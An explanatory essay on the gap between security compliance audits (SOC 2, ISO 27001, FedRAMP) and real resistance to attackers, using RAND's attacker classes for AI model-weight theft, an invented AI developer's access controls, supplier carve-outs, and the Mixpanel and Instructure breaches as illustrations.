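# Why security compliance audits show that controls exist, not that they would stop a skilled attacker

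## What a security audit is, and what resistance to an attacker means

In a security audit, an independent party compares an organisation's security measures with a written set of requirements and reports how well they match. Companies that hold other people's data commission these audits because their customers, such as hospitals and banks, cannot inspect every software firm they buy from and ask for an auditor's report instead. AI developers sell to the same customers and provide the same documents: SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and, for cloud services sold to the US government, FedRAMP authorisations.

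### The parties and their vocabulary

An audit involves the audited organisation's management, the auditor, and the customer who later relies on the result. Most audit reports stay confidential, but METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is public and serves as an example here. METR is a nonprofit of about thirty people that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems. Its management described the platform it runs its tests on, identified the risks, selected the criteria and signed an assertion that its security measures were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance, a firm in Tampa, Florida, examined the evidence and gave its opinion on the description and the design. The intended readers are METR's users, business partners and regulators, and the auditor restricted the report to those who understand, among other things, "internal control and its limitations." The customer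 has little say in any of this. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the audited organisation picks the auditor.

A control is a measure an organisation takes to meet a security aim. For example, METR reviews its users' access rights every quarter so that nobody keeps more permissions than their job requires. An auditor judges controls against requirements called criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the SOC 2 criteria, which cover areas such as access, system operations and change management. The criteria specify what an organisation should achieve, and the organisation chooses the controls.

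An auditor can find that a control is suitably designed, that it is in place, and that it operated. The quarterly access review, for example, is suitably designed if a review every three months, done as described, would satisfy the criterion on access. It is in place if METR has set it up, with a person responsible and a list to check. It operated if the reviews took place every quarter during the audit period. A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells such audits, gives the example in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) of an alert from a monitoring tool, which proves that the tool is running and produces alerts, but not that anyone consistently dealt with them.

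When a control fails to operate as described, the auditor records a deviation, or "exception". If METR's staff skipped one spring review, that would be one deviation. If a control worked as described over the period, the auditor credits it with "operating effectiveness". The auditor judges this against the organisation's own description of the control and the criterion it serves, though an outsider may take the phrase to mean that the control was effective against intruders.

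The opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed to give "reasonable assurance" that METR would achieve its service commitments and system requirements, provided that the controls operated effectively and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied the controls expected of it. METR set its own security commitments. They include sensible measures such as encryption, intrusion detection, regular vulnerability scans and penetration tests, but the opinion does not specify an attacker whom these measures should stop. Under "inherent limitations" the auditor also lists the possibility of human error and "the circumvention of controls", which is what an intruder tries to achieve.

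### Attestation, certification, authorisation

SOC 2 is an attestation, meaning an independent accountant's opinion on whether management's statement about its controls is fairly stated. It therefore produces a report rather than a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes, although companies often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The form comes from financial auditing. In 1992 the AICPA issued a standard named SAS 70 for reporting on suppliers whose controls could affect their customers' financial statements. Zeltser writes that buyers began to treat SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although they were not designed for that, and that suppliers could choose which controls to show. The AICPA replaced the standard in 2010. SOC 2 improved on it by adding prescribed criteria and a written assertion for which management is accountable. A Type I SOC 2 report covers the design of controls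 at one date, and a Type II report also covers their operation over a period.

In a certification, an independent body confirms in writing that a product, process or system meets specified requirements, and the customer receives a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 27001 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, but external bodies do the certifying. They certify an "information security management system", meaning the procedures by which an organisation identifies its risks, decides what to do about them and checks the results. The 2022 edition includes a list of 93 controls, which ISO groups as organisational, people, physical and technological. According to the abstract reproduced in StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, conformity means that an organisation has put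 in place a system to manage its risks. Such a system is useful, because a firm that never considers what could go wrong will protect itself badly. But a firm can follow the procedures faithfully, decide to accept the risk of espionage by a foreign state, and keep its certificate.

Authorisation is a decision to use a system and accept the risk. Each US government agency makes its own decision, called an Authorization to Operate. Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider goes through one assessment and every agency can reuse the evidence, so agencies do not have to repeat the work. An independent assessor usually carries out the assessment, and FedRAMP makes the final judgement on it. Providers must keep reporting on their security afterwards. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* says the programme's purpose is to help agencies adopt commercial services with less money, effort and time, and that FedRAMP is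 "not an oversight or enforcement body".

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced new rules in June, binding on everyone from 1 January 2027, under which a service that passes is "FedRAMP Certified". The new term replaces "FedRAMP authorization", which people confused with an agency's own Authorization to Operate, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The statute still uses the old word, and both will circulate for years. FedRAMP certifies the service, and an official in each agency accepts the risk of using it for particular data in a particular configuration. According to FedRAMP, one agency's acceptance does not bind the government as a whole. The certificates come in classes from A to D, which FedRAMP (2026) defines by the assurance that a service supplies, from "minimal" to "significant", and no class corresponds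 to a type of attacker.

### Resistance

The quantity that a worried customer cares about is a different one. Resistance, as the word is used here, is the chance that a given attacker, with given money, time and skill, fails to get what he wants from a given system. For a system S and an attacker A:

resistance(S, A) = 1 − P(A succeeds against S)

Resistance depends on both the company and the attacker, so a figure for it is meaningless without both. A company can have 95 per cent resistance to a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool and 10 per cent to a foreign intelligence service, on the same day and with the same controls.

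Suppose a company installs every security patch within a week, and an auditor finds no exceptions over a whole year. Attackers who rely on flaws the vendor has already fixed will now mostly fail. Prompt patching does not hinder an attacker with a zero-day, which is a flaw that has no patch because the vendor doesn't know about it. The chance of a break-in through a software flaw therefore depends heavily on which kind of attacker the company faces, even though the audit finding is the same and true in both cases.

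Counting the controls that passed also fails to measure resistance, because an attacker needs only one route that works. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists 38 ways an attacker could steal an AI model, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Many of these work independently of each other. A company can guard its main servers well and still have the model stolen from a forgotten second copy, and spending more on software security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes.

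RAND asked experts how feasible each of these attacks was for a given class of attacker against a specified target. The scores, from 1 to 5, roughly represent the likelihood that a single operation by that class of attacker succeeds. The target is an average technology company with ordinary, widely available protections, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. An operation succeeds only if the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and he is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. Although the scores are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, they estimate the likelihood that matters for judging resistance to an attacker.

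RAND also warns that the scores describe one operation, and a determined adversary may mount several. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices the first will be readier for the second and an attacker learns too, so the figure only illustrates how quickly a low risk can grow over repeated attempts.

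### Model weights and the attackers who might want them

The hardest case for any audit is a state-backed attacker pursuing a target worth years of effort. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are such a target. Training concentrates enormous amounts of computing, data and research in one set of files. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids most of the development cost. To run the model, he needs computers and knowledge of its structure, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He also avoids the developer's usage limits and monitoring, which matters to a government that wants the model for purposes the developer would refuse.

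RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe who might attempt such a theft. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the class of attack that a system at that level should withstand.

| Attack | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
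| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal attack infrastructure, no existing access | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major infrastructure. Or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
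| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people from varied professions; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion; infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

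The resource figures are rough upper bounds for individual operations, not for countries. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they want most. A developer therefore has to consider how badly a state wants its weights as well as which state it is. The last column also uses weaker wording for SL5 than for the lower levels. RAND says a system up to SL4 "can likely" thwart the attack, but for SL5 it says only that one "could plausibly" claim this. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" to achieve.

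RAND gave every level a benchmark, a list of the measures its experts thought a system at that level would need at minimum. The level itself is still defined by an outcome, and RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor "a compliance regime." A company could have every measure listed for SL3 in place and still fall short of SL3 if a syndicate could get in by a route that the listed measures don't cover. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five attacker classes from 2024 and extends the approach to the research know-how behind AI models. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to keep the two sets of levels apart.

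A clean audit report is one with a favourable opinion and few or no deviations. Its value as evidence of resistance to an attacker A is how much higher P(A fails | clean report) is than P(A fails | no report). There is good reason to expect a difference for less capable attackers, because RAND's first two security levels consist largely of established good practice, such as multifactor authentication, prompt updates and access logs, and auditors examine much of this. It is much less clear whether any difference remains against OC4 and OC5 attackers, and the answer depends on what an auditor does when testing a control.

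## How an auditor tests one control

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, keeps the weights of its best model on a cluster of linked storage machines. An engineer who wants access submits a request in the company's approval software, and a manager approves or refuses it. To log in, the engineer needs a password and a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a laptop and proves its identity cryptographically. Every quarter a manager reviews the list of people with access and removes anyone who no longer needs it. Larkfield has commissioned a SOC 2 Type II report covering January to December, during which its managers approved 120 access requests.

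### From criterion to control

The auditor starts with the closest criterion, CC6.1, which covers logical access, meaning access through software rather than through a door. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires an organisation to guard its information assets with software and system designs that control who can reach them, so that security events don't stop it from meeting its objectives. In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. These objectives can be loose. For example, the software firm OneTrust (2025) promises its customers a level of security "appropriate to the level of risk", according to its Type II report.

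The AICPA lists ten "points of focus" under CC6.1, among them authenticating users, dividing the network into segments and protecting encryption keys. These points are guidance, so a company may adapt one that doesn't suit it, and the auditor need not assess whether the company addressed every one. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the new points encourage companies to consider every type of account, including those of contractors and automated services. At Larkfield, the program that loads the weights to run the model also has an account on the cluster. A program cannot plug in a hardware key, so an attacker who steals that account's credentials doesn't have to get past the control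 that protects the engineers' accounts.

The criteria mention attackers, but only in general terms. CC6.6 calls for measures against threats from outside the system. A point of focus under CC3.2, the risk assessment criterion, has the company identify threats from malicious acts and estimate how likely they are. No criterion specifies whether the attacker is a bored student or a team of a hundred at an intelligence agency, so the company decides that for itself.

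Management then writes the control. Under Larkfield's control, access to the weights cluster requires a documented request, a manager's approval before access begins, and a hardware key, and management must review access every quarter. OneTrust has similar controls, and places its login requirement under CC6.1 and its manager approvals and quarterly reviews under CC6.2 and CC6.3, which cover granting, changing and removing access.

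Larkfield could have written a more ambitious control, such as that no single employee can copy the weights off the cluster. A customer worried about theft would much prefer that control, but it would be expensive to build and awkward to prove, whereas a manager's approval leaves a dated record every time. Zeltser observes that companies decide how their controls address each criterion and have an incentive to choose controls that produce favourable evidence.

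### How ISO 27001 gets to a list of controls

Under ISO 27001, a company chooses its controls based on its own risks. It sets rules for which risks it will accept, identifies how its information could leak, become corrupted or become unavailable, and gives each risk an owner. It estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood. For each risk it wants to reduce, it works out which controls it needs, then compares them with the standard's list of 93 to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. The company then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether it has implemented them, and justifies leaving out any of the 93.

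Larkfield's risk assessment could therefore list the threat "a foreign intelligence service bribes an employee to copy the weights" and give approval by two managers as the response. A certifier can then ask why two managers are enough. SOC 2 also requires a risk assessment, but ISO 27001 ties the choice of controls to it more closely.

Larkfield could also rate the threat as unlikely, or accept it, and still get its certificate. The certifier checks that the company followed its method and that the controls match the Statement of Applicability. He doesn't make his own estimate of what foreign intelligence services can do. A customer who wants to know which attackers Larkfield had in mind would need to ask for the Statement of Applicability and the risk assessment behind it, because the certificate includes neither. SOC 2 is better in one respect, because a Type II report lists every test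 the auditor made and its result.

### Four kinds of test

Auditors can ask about a control (inquiry), watch it work (observation), examine the records it leaves (inspection), or carry it out themselves (reperformance). PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, ranks these methods in that order, from the weakest evidence they ordinarily produce to the strongest. It also bars auditors from relying on inquiry alone. SOC 2 auditors follow the AICPA's separate attestation standards but describe their tests in the same terms.

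| Test | What the auditor does at Larkfield | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks a manager how she decides on requests | She knows the procedure |
| Observation | Watches an engineer log in to the cluster | The login asked for a key on that occasion |
| Inspection | Reads the login settings, the records of 25 of the 120 requests, and the quarterly reviews | The settings require a key, a manager approved those 25 requests before access began, and the reviews took place |
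| Reperformance | Repeats one quarterly review from the access list and the staff list | The manager who did that review reached the right result |

In practice, auditors rely mostly on inspection. Schellman, the firm that audited OneTrust, lists its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection, but not reperformance. It tested manager approval by reading the access requests for a sample of new employees. It tested the login requirement by inspecting the settings and the login process, and the quarterly reviews by reading the records for a sample of quarters.

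Auditors gather less evidence for some tests. OneTrust has a tool that alerts administrators when someone may have changed files on its production systems without permission. Schellman asked an analyst whether administrators reviewed the alerts, then inspected the tool's settings and one example alert. KPMG calls this approach a "test of one", and its example of the unattended alert resembles this case.

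### Three ways to the weights

An attacker who infects an engineer's laptop doesn't need her hardware key. Once she has logged in, the cluster recognises her laptop by a session token, a string of characters that saves her from logging in again for every action. The attacker can copy the token and send it from his own machine, and the cluster will treat him as the engineer. The control still passes all the auditor's tests, because the settings require a key and the engineer used one. Even an auditor who tried to log in without a key would only confirm that the cluster refuses such logins.

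It might also help if Larkfield tied each session to one device or ended sessions quickly. The auditor would test those controls if management had written them down, but what the test showed would again depend on the wording. Under OneTrust's control, for example, remote sessions end after a "predefined period of time of inactivity". Schellman confirmed the setting, but the report doesn't give the length of the period. An attacker who keeps a stolen session active would not trigger such a limit.

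A flaw in the approval software could also let the attacker add an account to the cluster without a request. An auditor could catch this by starting from the list of accounts and looking for the request behind each one, provided the account is in his sample. He would miss it if he started from the list of requests and checked that each had an approval. Schellman's description of its methods covers testing in both directions. The manager might also notice the unfamiliar name during the quarterly review.

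A more skilled attacker uses the flaw to create a request with a manager's approval attached, in the name of a real engineer whose password and key he also controls. Whichever way the auditor works, he now finds a complete record. Auditors check whether the lists and reports a company's systems produce are accurate and complete, but those checks are meant to find missing or garbled data. They are a poor defence against someone who can write convincing records. Regular vulnerability scans, another common control, would find the flaw if the scanner's makers already knew about it.

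The bribed manager is the hardest case. She approves a request from an accomplice on the staff, on time and in the right form, and at the end of the quarter she confirms that he still needs access. An auditor who inspects the records finds nothing wrong. An auditor who repeats her review has only the company's own records of who needs what access, which she helped write. Under AS 2201, a test of operating effectiveness also covers whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do so, and the bribed manager has both.

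A good auditor could still object to the design. CC6.3 requires companies to consider segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process, and at Larkfield one manager can both grant access and review it. If the auditor objected, Larkfield might add a second approver, and the attacker would have to corrupt two people. An audit works this well only when the auditor thinks about how someone would abuse the procedure, and an auditor can check whether the procedure took place without doing so.

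### Where a penetration test comes in

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for ways into their systems, might have found the flaw in the approval software or tried to reuse a session token. In a point of focus under CC4.1, the AICPA lists penetration testing among the ways management can evaluate its controls, along with internal audits and ISO certification. Points of focus are optional, so a company can meet CC4.1 without a penetration test.

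Many companies commission a penetration test anyway. OneTrust's controls include a yearly test by an outside firm. Schellman read that firm's report and the evidence of follow-up, and concluded that the test had taken place and that OneTrust had tracked its remediation plans to resolution. This check has some value, because a company that left serious findings untouched would risk an exception. But the audit result doesn't record which systems the testers could attack, how long they had or how far they got. A customer has to ask for the testers' report to learn any of that.

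### From deviation to opinion

One of the 25 requests that Larkfield's auditor examines shows a deviation. An engineer received access on a Monday, but the manager didn't record her approval until that Wednesday. The auditor asks what happened and learns that the manager had agreed in conversation but forgotten to record it. He then considers whether other controls made up for the lapse, such as the next quarterly review, which confirmed that the engineer needed the access.

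The deviation appears in the report, but it need not change the opinion. For financial audits, the PCAOB says a control can count as effective without operating perfectly, because internal control never offers absolute assurance. Schellman found that one of 25 sampled new employees at OneTrust had not completed security training when hired, and still gave a favourable opinion. Inferring the lapse rate in Larkfield's other 95 requests from one lapse in 25 is a sampling problem.

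Larkfield's one deviation involved a legitimate engineer who had a good reason to be on the cluster. The stolen session, the bribed manager and the forged approval produced no deviations, because in each case the control operated as described, or appeared to. The number of deviations therefore measures how consistently a company follows its procedures, and a customer should not read it as the number of openings an attacker could use.

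The auditor's opinion on Larkfield would follow the standard form that Schellman used for OneTrust. That opinion has the same wording on design as the one on METR and adds that the controls "operated effectively" throughout the period. Both opinions use the standard of "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. In the OneTrust report, Schellman obtained reasonable assurance that its findings about the controls were correct, and the controls gave reasonable assurance that OneTrust kept its commitments. Schellman puts no percentage on either, and nobody could convert them into the probability that a particular attacker would fail.

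Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), an article by AICPA staff, explains that an examination of this kind requires the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the subject matter, judged against the criteria, is "free from material misstatement", which here means that Larkfield's account of its controls is not materially false. Larkfield states that a manager approves each request before access begins. Apart from the one late entry, that remains true after the bribe. A theft that nobody has noticed does not change the report, but if Larkfield discovered it, Larkfield would have to consider whether to disclose it, because a SOC 2 report covers significant incidents that resulted from failed controls.

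In February 2026, the AICPA proposed changes to the standard that would require auditors to do more to assess the risk of fraud and to evaluate the information they use as evidence. This could make forged records somewhat easier to catch. The new standard would take effect on or after 15 June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026).

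### What "operating effectively" covers

Critics of SOC 2 often make stronger claims than this. *Who Gives a SOC 2?*, a blog post by Edera, which sells security software, argues that a report shows only that "security controls existed during a limited audit window" and that an auditor saw them operating. The post compares the audit to collecting screenshots.

A Type II auditor who tests a control properly checks that it was in use, not just that it existed, and so would discover an alarm that nobody had ever switched on. For employees who had left OneTrust, Schellman read the termination tickets and then checked the lists of administrators to see whether their access had been removed. The second check examined the systems themselves, so a completed ticket alone would not have been enough to pass it. KPMG gives the example of rules about who may change a software team's code, which the team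 can also turn off. A thorough auditor looks for monitoring that shows the rules stayed on throughout the period, while a superficial one only confirms that they are on today.

This kind of regularity makes a company harder to attack, because many intruders get in through a lapse, such as an account that still works months after its owner left. A company that removes access every time, and has an outsider check that it does, leaves fewer such accounts to exploit. The auditor also judges a control's design, and a competent one will reject a control that plainly would not protect the data. But auditors judge design against general criteria and the company's own commitments, so their approval is most informative about familiar attacks that any professional would expect the company to handle.

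The tests in a Type II audit check whether the control exists as management described it and whether it ran when it should have in the instances the auditor examined. The auditor notes any lapses. "Effective" is too strong a word for a control that passes these tests, because it suggests that the control would stop an intruder.

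## What the audit leaves out: scope, carve-outs and customers' duties

A SOC 2 opinion covers one system, which management defines in a document called the system description, and the auditor tests only that system. Larkfield's auditor tested access to the weights cluster because management had included the cluster in the system, but management could have left it out.

### How management draws the boundary

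The description explains what service the company provides and what it uses to provide it. The study guide CPA Exams Mastery lists infrastructure, software, data, people and processes as its usual contents, along with anything the company excludes. Management therefore decides which products, offices and networks belong to the system. Management uses the AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) to write the description, and the auditor uses the same criteria to evaluate it. In practice, the auditor often drafts the description and the company checks it, according to the audit firm Linford & Company. The auditor is then evaluating his own text. It may be fuller than one the company would have written, but he still relies on management to tell him which networks exist.

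Management also chooses which of the AICPA's five trust categories the audit covers. The accounting firm Crowe explains in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* that every SOC 2 report must address security, meaning protection from unauthorised access. Availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy are optional. If Larkfield leaves out confidentiality, its auditor doesn't apply the two criteria on identifying confidential information and disposing of it. The security criteria still apply to the weights if they are inside the boundary.

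Verisign's *DNSSEC SOC3 TLD GTLD Zones* (2018) shows both choices. Verisign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, limited its statement to the system that adds cryptographic signatures to internet address records, so customers can't learn anything from it about the company's other systems. Verisign chose to cover security, availability and processing integrity. It left out confidentiality and privacy, which is sensible for records that anyone may look up.

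Zeltser warns that software companies have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes from the audit. They can also have honest reasons to keep the scope narrow. A hospital that uses Larkfield's model has little interest in the security of Larkfield's careers website, and CPA Exams Mastery cautions that including too much makes the essential details hard to find. Readers can't tell from the scope alone why a company chose it.

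Some systems are left out of the audit because people forgot about them. Many companies collect audit evidence with software that checks settings automatically. KPMG points out that such a tool may confirm that the databases it monitors are encrypted, but someone still has to establish that it monitors all the databases that matter. If a Larkfield researcher copies the weights to a spare server for an experiment and nobody has listed that server, the auditor won't check it.

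The AICPA is revising both its description criteria and its trust services criteria. In November 2026 it asked for comments on new description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Its October draft of the trust services criteria adds points of focus on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and the management of training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If approved, the draft will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The new topics that Umesh lists do not include the theft of model weights. Auditors would in any case consider the new points only for the system that management has described.

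An ISO 27001 certificate also has a limited scope. The company decides which sites and activities its management system covers, and the certificate includes a short scope statement, such as "development and operation of the Larkfield API at the London office". (An API lets customers' software send requests to the model.) The certifier judges only what is in that scope, so a research laboratory in another city could be poorly protected without affecting the certificate. But the standard requires the company to consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it, so a certifier could object if the API relied on the laboratory's servers.

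### Suppliers inside and outside the audit

Larkfield rents the machines in its cluster from a cloud host, whose guards and locks help protect the weights. SOC 2 auditors call a supplier a subservice organisation when a company needs that supplier's controls to keep its own commitments. The company's management can treat such a supplier in one of two ways.

Under the carve-out method, the company leaves the supplier's controls out of the audited system. The company must still describe the supplier's services, the types of controls it expects the supplier to have and how it monitors the supplier, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. The auditor doesn't test whether the supplier has the expected controls. METR used this method for Amazon Web Services.

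Under the inclusive method, the description, the auditor's tests and a single opinion all cover both the company and its supplier, according to *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* by the consultancy Compass IT Compliance. The supplier's management must also sign its own assertion. The method therefore needs a cooperative supplier, and Schellman says companies may carve a supplier out because full cooperation is hard to get. Scytale's *Carved Out vs Inclusive Method* says carve-outs are more common because the inclusive method is expensive and requires the supplier's involvement.

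A company that carves out a supplier must still include the criterion that the supplier helps it meet. Even if Larkfield depends entirely on its host for the server room's locks, it can't mark the physical access criterion "not applicable", as Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) makes clear. Readers of the report therefore learn that the requirement exists and that Larkfield relies on someone else to meet it.

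Larkfield also relies on its customers to guard the API keys it gives them, which are secret strings that identify each customer's software, and to ask for new ones if they leak. Auditors call this a complementary user entity control, which OpenExamPrep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* (2026) defines as a control that the company assumes its customers will apply so that its own controls can meet their objectives. If a hospital publishes its key by accident, a stranger can use the model in the hospital's name, even if every control at Larkfield operated as described. The auditor doesn't visit the hospital, so the hospital's security staff need to carry out the listed customer controls themselves.

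### A control that nobody tested

Suppose the cloud host rents part of a building from a data-centre operator, whose technicians replace failed disks. Some of those disks hold pieces of Larkfield's weights, so someone must destroy the disks. Each of the three companies commissions a SOC 2 report and carves out its supplier.

| Report | What the auditor tested | Who should destroy the old disks, according to the company |
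|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Access to the weights cluster | The cloud host |
| Cloud host | The host's software, staff and own buildings | The data-centre operator, in rented buildings |
| Data-centre operator | Doors, cameras, power and cooling | Its tenants, including the host |

The host and the operator each rely on the other to destroy the disks. No auditor has tested disk destruction in that building, perhaps because nobody does it, and all three companies can still receive clean opinions. Those opinions would be true, because each auditor reported only on one company's system and stated his assumptions about the others. A technician could sell the disks without causing a deviation in any of the three reports. If Larkfield had encrypted the disks and kept the keys elsewhere, the technician would have little worth selling.

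A careful company would catch this. The host is the operator's customer, so the tenants' duties listed in the operator's report apply to it, and its staff should compare that list with what they expect the operator to do. The audit guide Ciferi notes that an auditor who relies on the international counterpart of these reports must still test the duties it assigns to the customer. Larkfield's customers would find the gap harder to catch, because they would need all three reports and the operator may share its report only with its tenants.

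Under the inclusive method, Larkfield could include the host in its description, and the auditor would test both companies. But if the host's part of the description carved out the data-centre operator, the disks would still be outside the audit.

### When the weights are outside the boundary

Suppose Larkfield redraws the boundary for next year's audit to cover only the public API, meaning the servers that answer customers' requests and the staff who run them. Management leaves out the research network, where Larkfield trains its models and keeps the weights cluster. It has a reasonable argument for this, because SOC 2 concerns a company's commitments to its customers. Larkfield has promised to protect customers' data, and none of that data is on the research network, so a theft of the weights from there would not break that promise.

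The auditor might object that the API servers load their copy of the weights from the cluster. If he accepts the boundary, he tests the servers, finds no deviations and gives a clean opinion, which is accurate for the API. But the report no longer includes tests of the cluster's access requests, hardware keys and quarterly reviews, and a customer who sees only a "SOC 2" badge on Larkfield's website won't notice the change.

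The audit supplies little evidence about whether the research network is secure. Larkfield knows what the weights are worth and may guard that network better than the API. Some tested controls may also protect it, for instance if all employees log in through the same system. Under the new boundary, however, the research network counts as outside the system for CC6.6, the criterion on outside threats. The auditor can therefore check whether an intruder in the research network could break into the API, but has no reason to check whether an intruder in the API could reach the research network and the weights.

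An attacker can use any route, whether or not an auditor has examined it. The system S whose resistance matters is therefore everything that leads to the weights, which can be much larger than the system in the report. Suppose that S has n routes and that attacker A has a chance pᵢ of succeeding by route i. If he knows the routes and starts with the easiest:

resistance(S, A) ≤ 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

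Suppose a criminal group has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding through Larkfield's API servers and a 30 per cent chance through its research network. Larkfield's resistance to that group is at most 70 per cent, and can be lower because the group may try a second route if the first fails. If a strict audit led Larkfield to halve the risk on the API servers, the ceiling would not change. An attacker who didn't know about the research network would do worse than this calculation implies, but an intelligence service with a year to spend will probably find it.

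The audit report might even help an attacker look for weaknesses. The blogger Zufarov, in *Your SOC 2 Report Is a Reconnaissance Document*, argues that attackers can learn from a report which login provider, monitoring tools and suppliers a company uses, and where the tested controls end. He is writing about reports that anyone can download, whereas most companies keep theirs confidential. This will keep the report from a casual attacker, but an intelligence service could get a copy by posing as a customer or stealing one from a real customer.

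### The Mixpanel and Instructure breaches

Mixpanel sells software that tracks how people use websites and apps. OpenAI used it on its website for developers who build on its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November, and OpenAI published its statement the next day. The attacker may have obtained names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attacker got in with a phishing text message, and dates the discovery to 8 November.

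OpenAI wrote that the Mixpanel breach "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". An auditor who had examined only those systems could have said the same, even though the attacker obtained details of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI mentioned no audit report, its own or Mixpanel's, so its statement does not show whether any auditor had tested the systems that failed. Mixpanel may not even have counted as a carved-out supplier. If OpenAI could keep its commitments without relying on Mixpanel's controls, Mixpanel was an ordinary vendor, which a SOC 2 report does not have to name. After the breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them.

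The 2026 breach at Instructure began inside the company's own product, Canvas, an online platform on which schools and universities run their courses. According to Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026), the company detected a criminal group in Canvas on 29 April and revoked the group's access, but the group had already taken data. Instructure believes the data included usernames, email addresses, enrolment information and messages. On 7 May the group returned through a second vulnerability and altered pages that some logged-in users saw. Instructure had added monitoring after the first attack, and it stopped the second about ten minutes after it began.

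Both times the attackers used an account from Free-For-Teacher, a free tier of Canvas. The weakness involved the free tier's support tickets, according to *Instructure Canvas LMS Cybersecurity Incident May 2026* (2026), a summary of Instructure's updates by the security firm Secure ISS. After the second attack, Instructure took Canvas offline and shut down the free tier. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Instructure said that shutting down the free tier gave it "the confidence to restore access to Canvas". The free tier was evidently a way into the platform used by paying institutions.

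Zufarov writes that Instructure held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report at the time, and that the free tier was outside the audited scope. He reproduces neither document, and Instructure mentions neither in its fact sheet, so his claim about scope is unconfirmed. Blaming the breach on the audit's scope would require the scope statement as evidence. Instructure could have had a clean report whether or not he is right. The auditors had no reason to test the free tier if it was out of scope. Even if it was in scope, they may have tested its controls and missed both vulnerabilities, because checking that a control operated doesn't involve searching for unknown flaws.

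### The case for carve-outs

A large cloud host has too many customers for each to send its own auditor. The auditors would inspect the same locks and settings, so each extra visit would add very little information. Scytale argues for this reason that a customer should rely on the supplier's own report when it already covers the service the customer uses. One auditor who spends months at the host will probably also learn more than a thousand who get an afternoon each.

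Customers can also see that a carve-out exists. Larkfield has to identify the host's services and list the controls it expects from the host, so a careful customer can ask for the host's report and compare it with that list. In the disk example, the comparison would show that the host had carved out the data-centre operator. The customer could then ask Larkfield who destroys the disks, even without seeing the operator's report.

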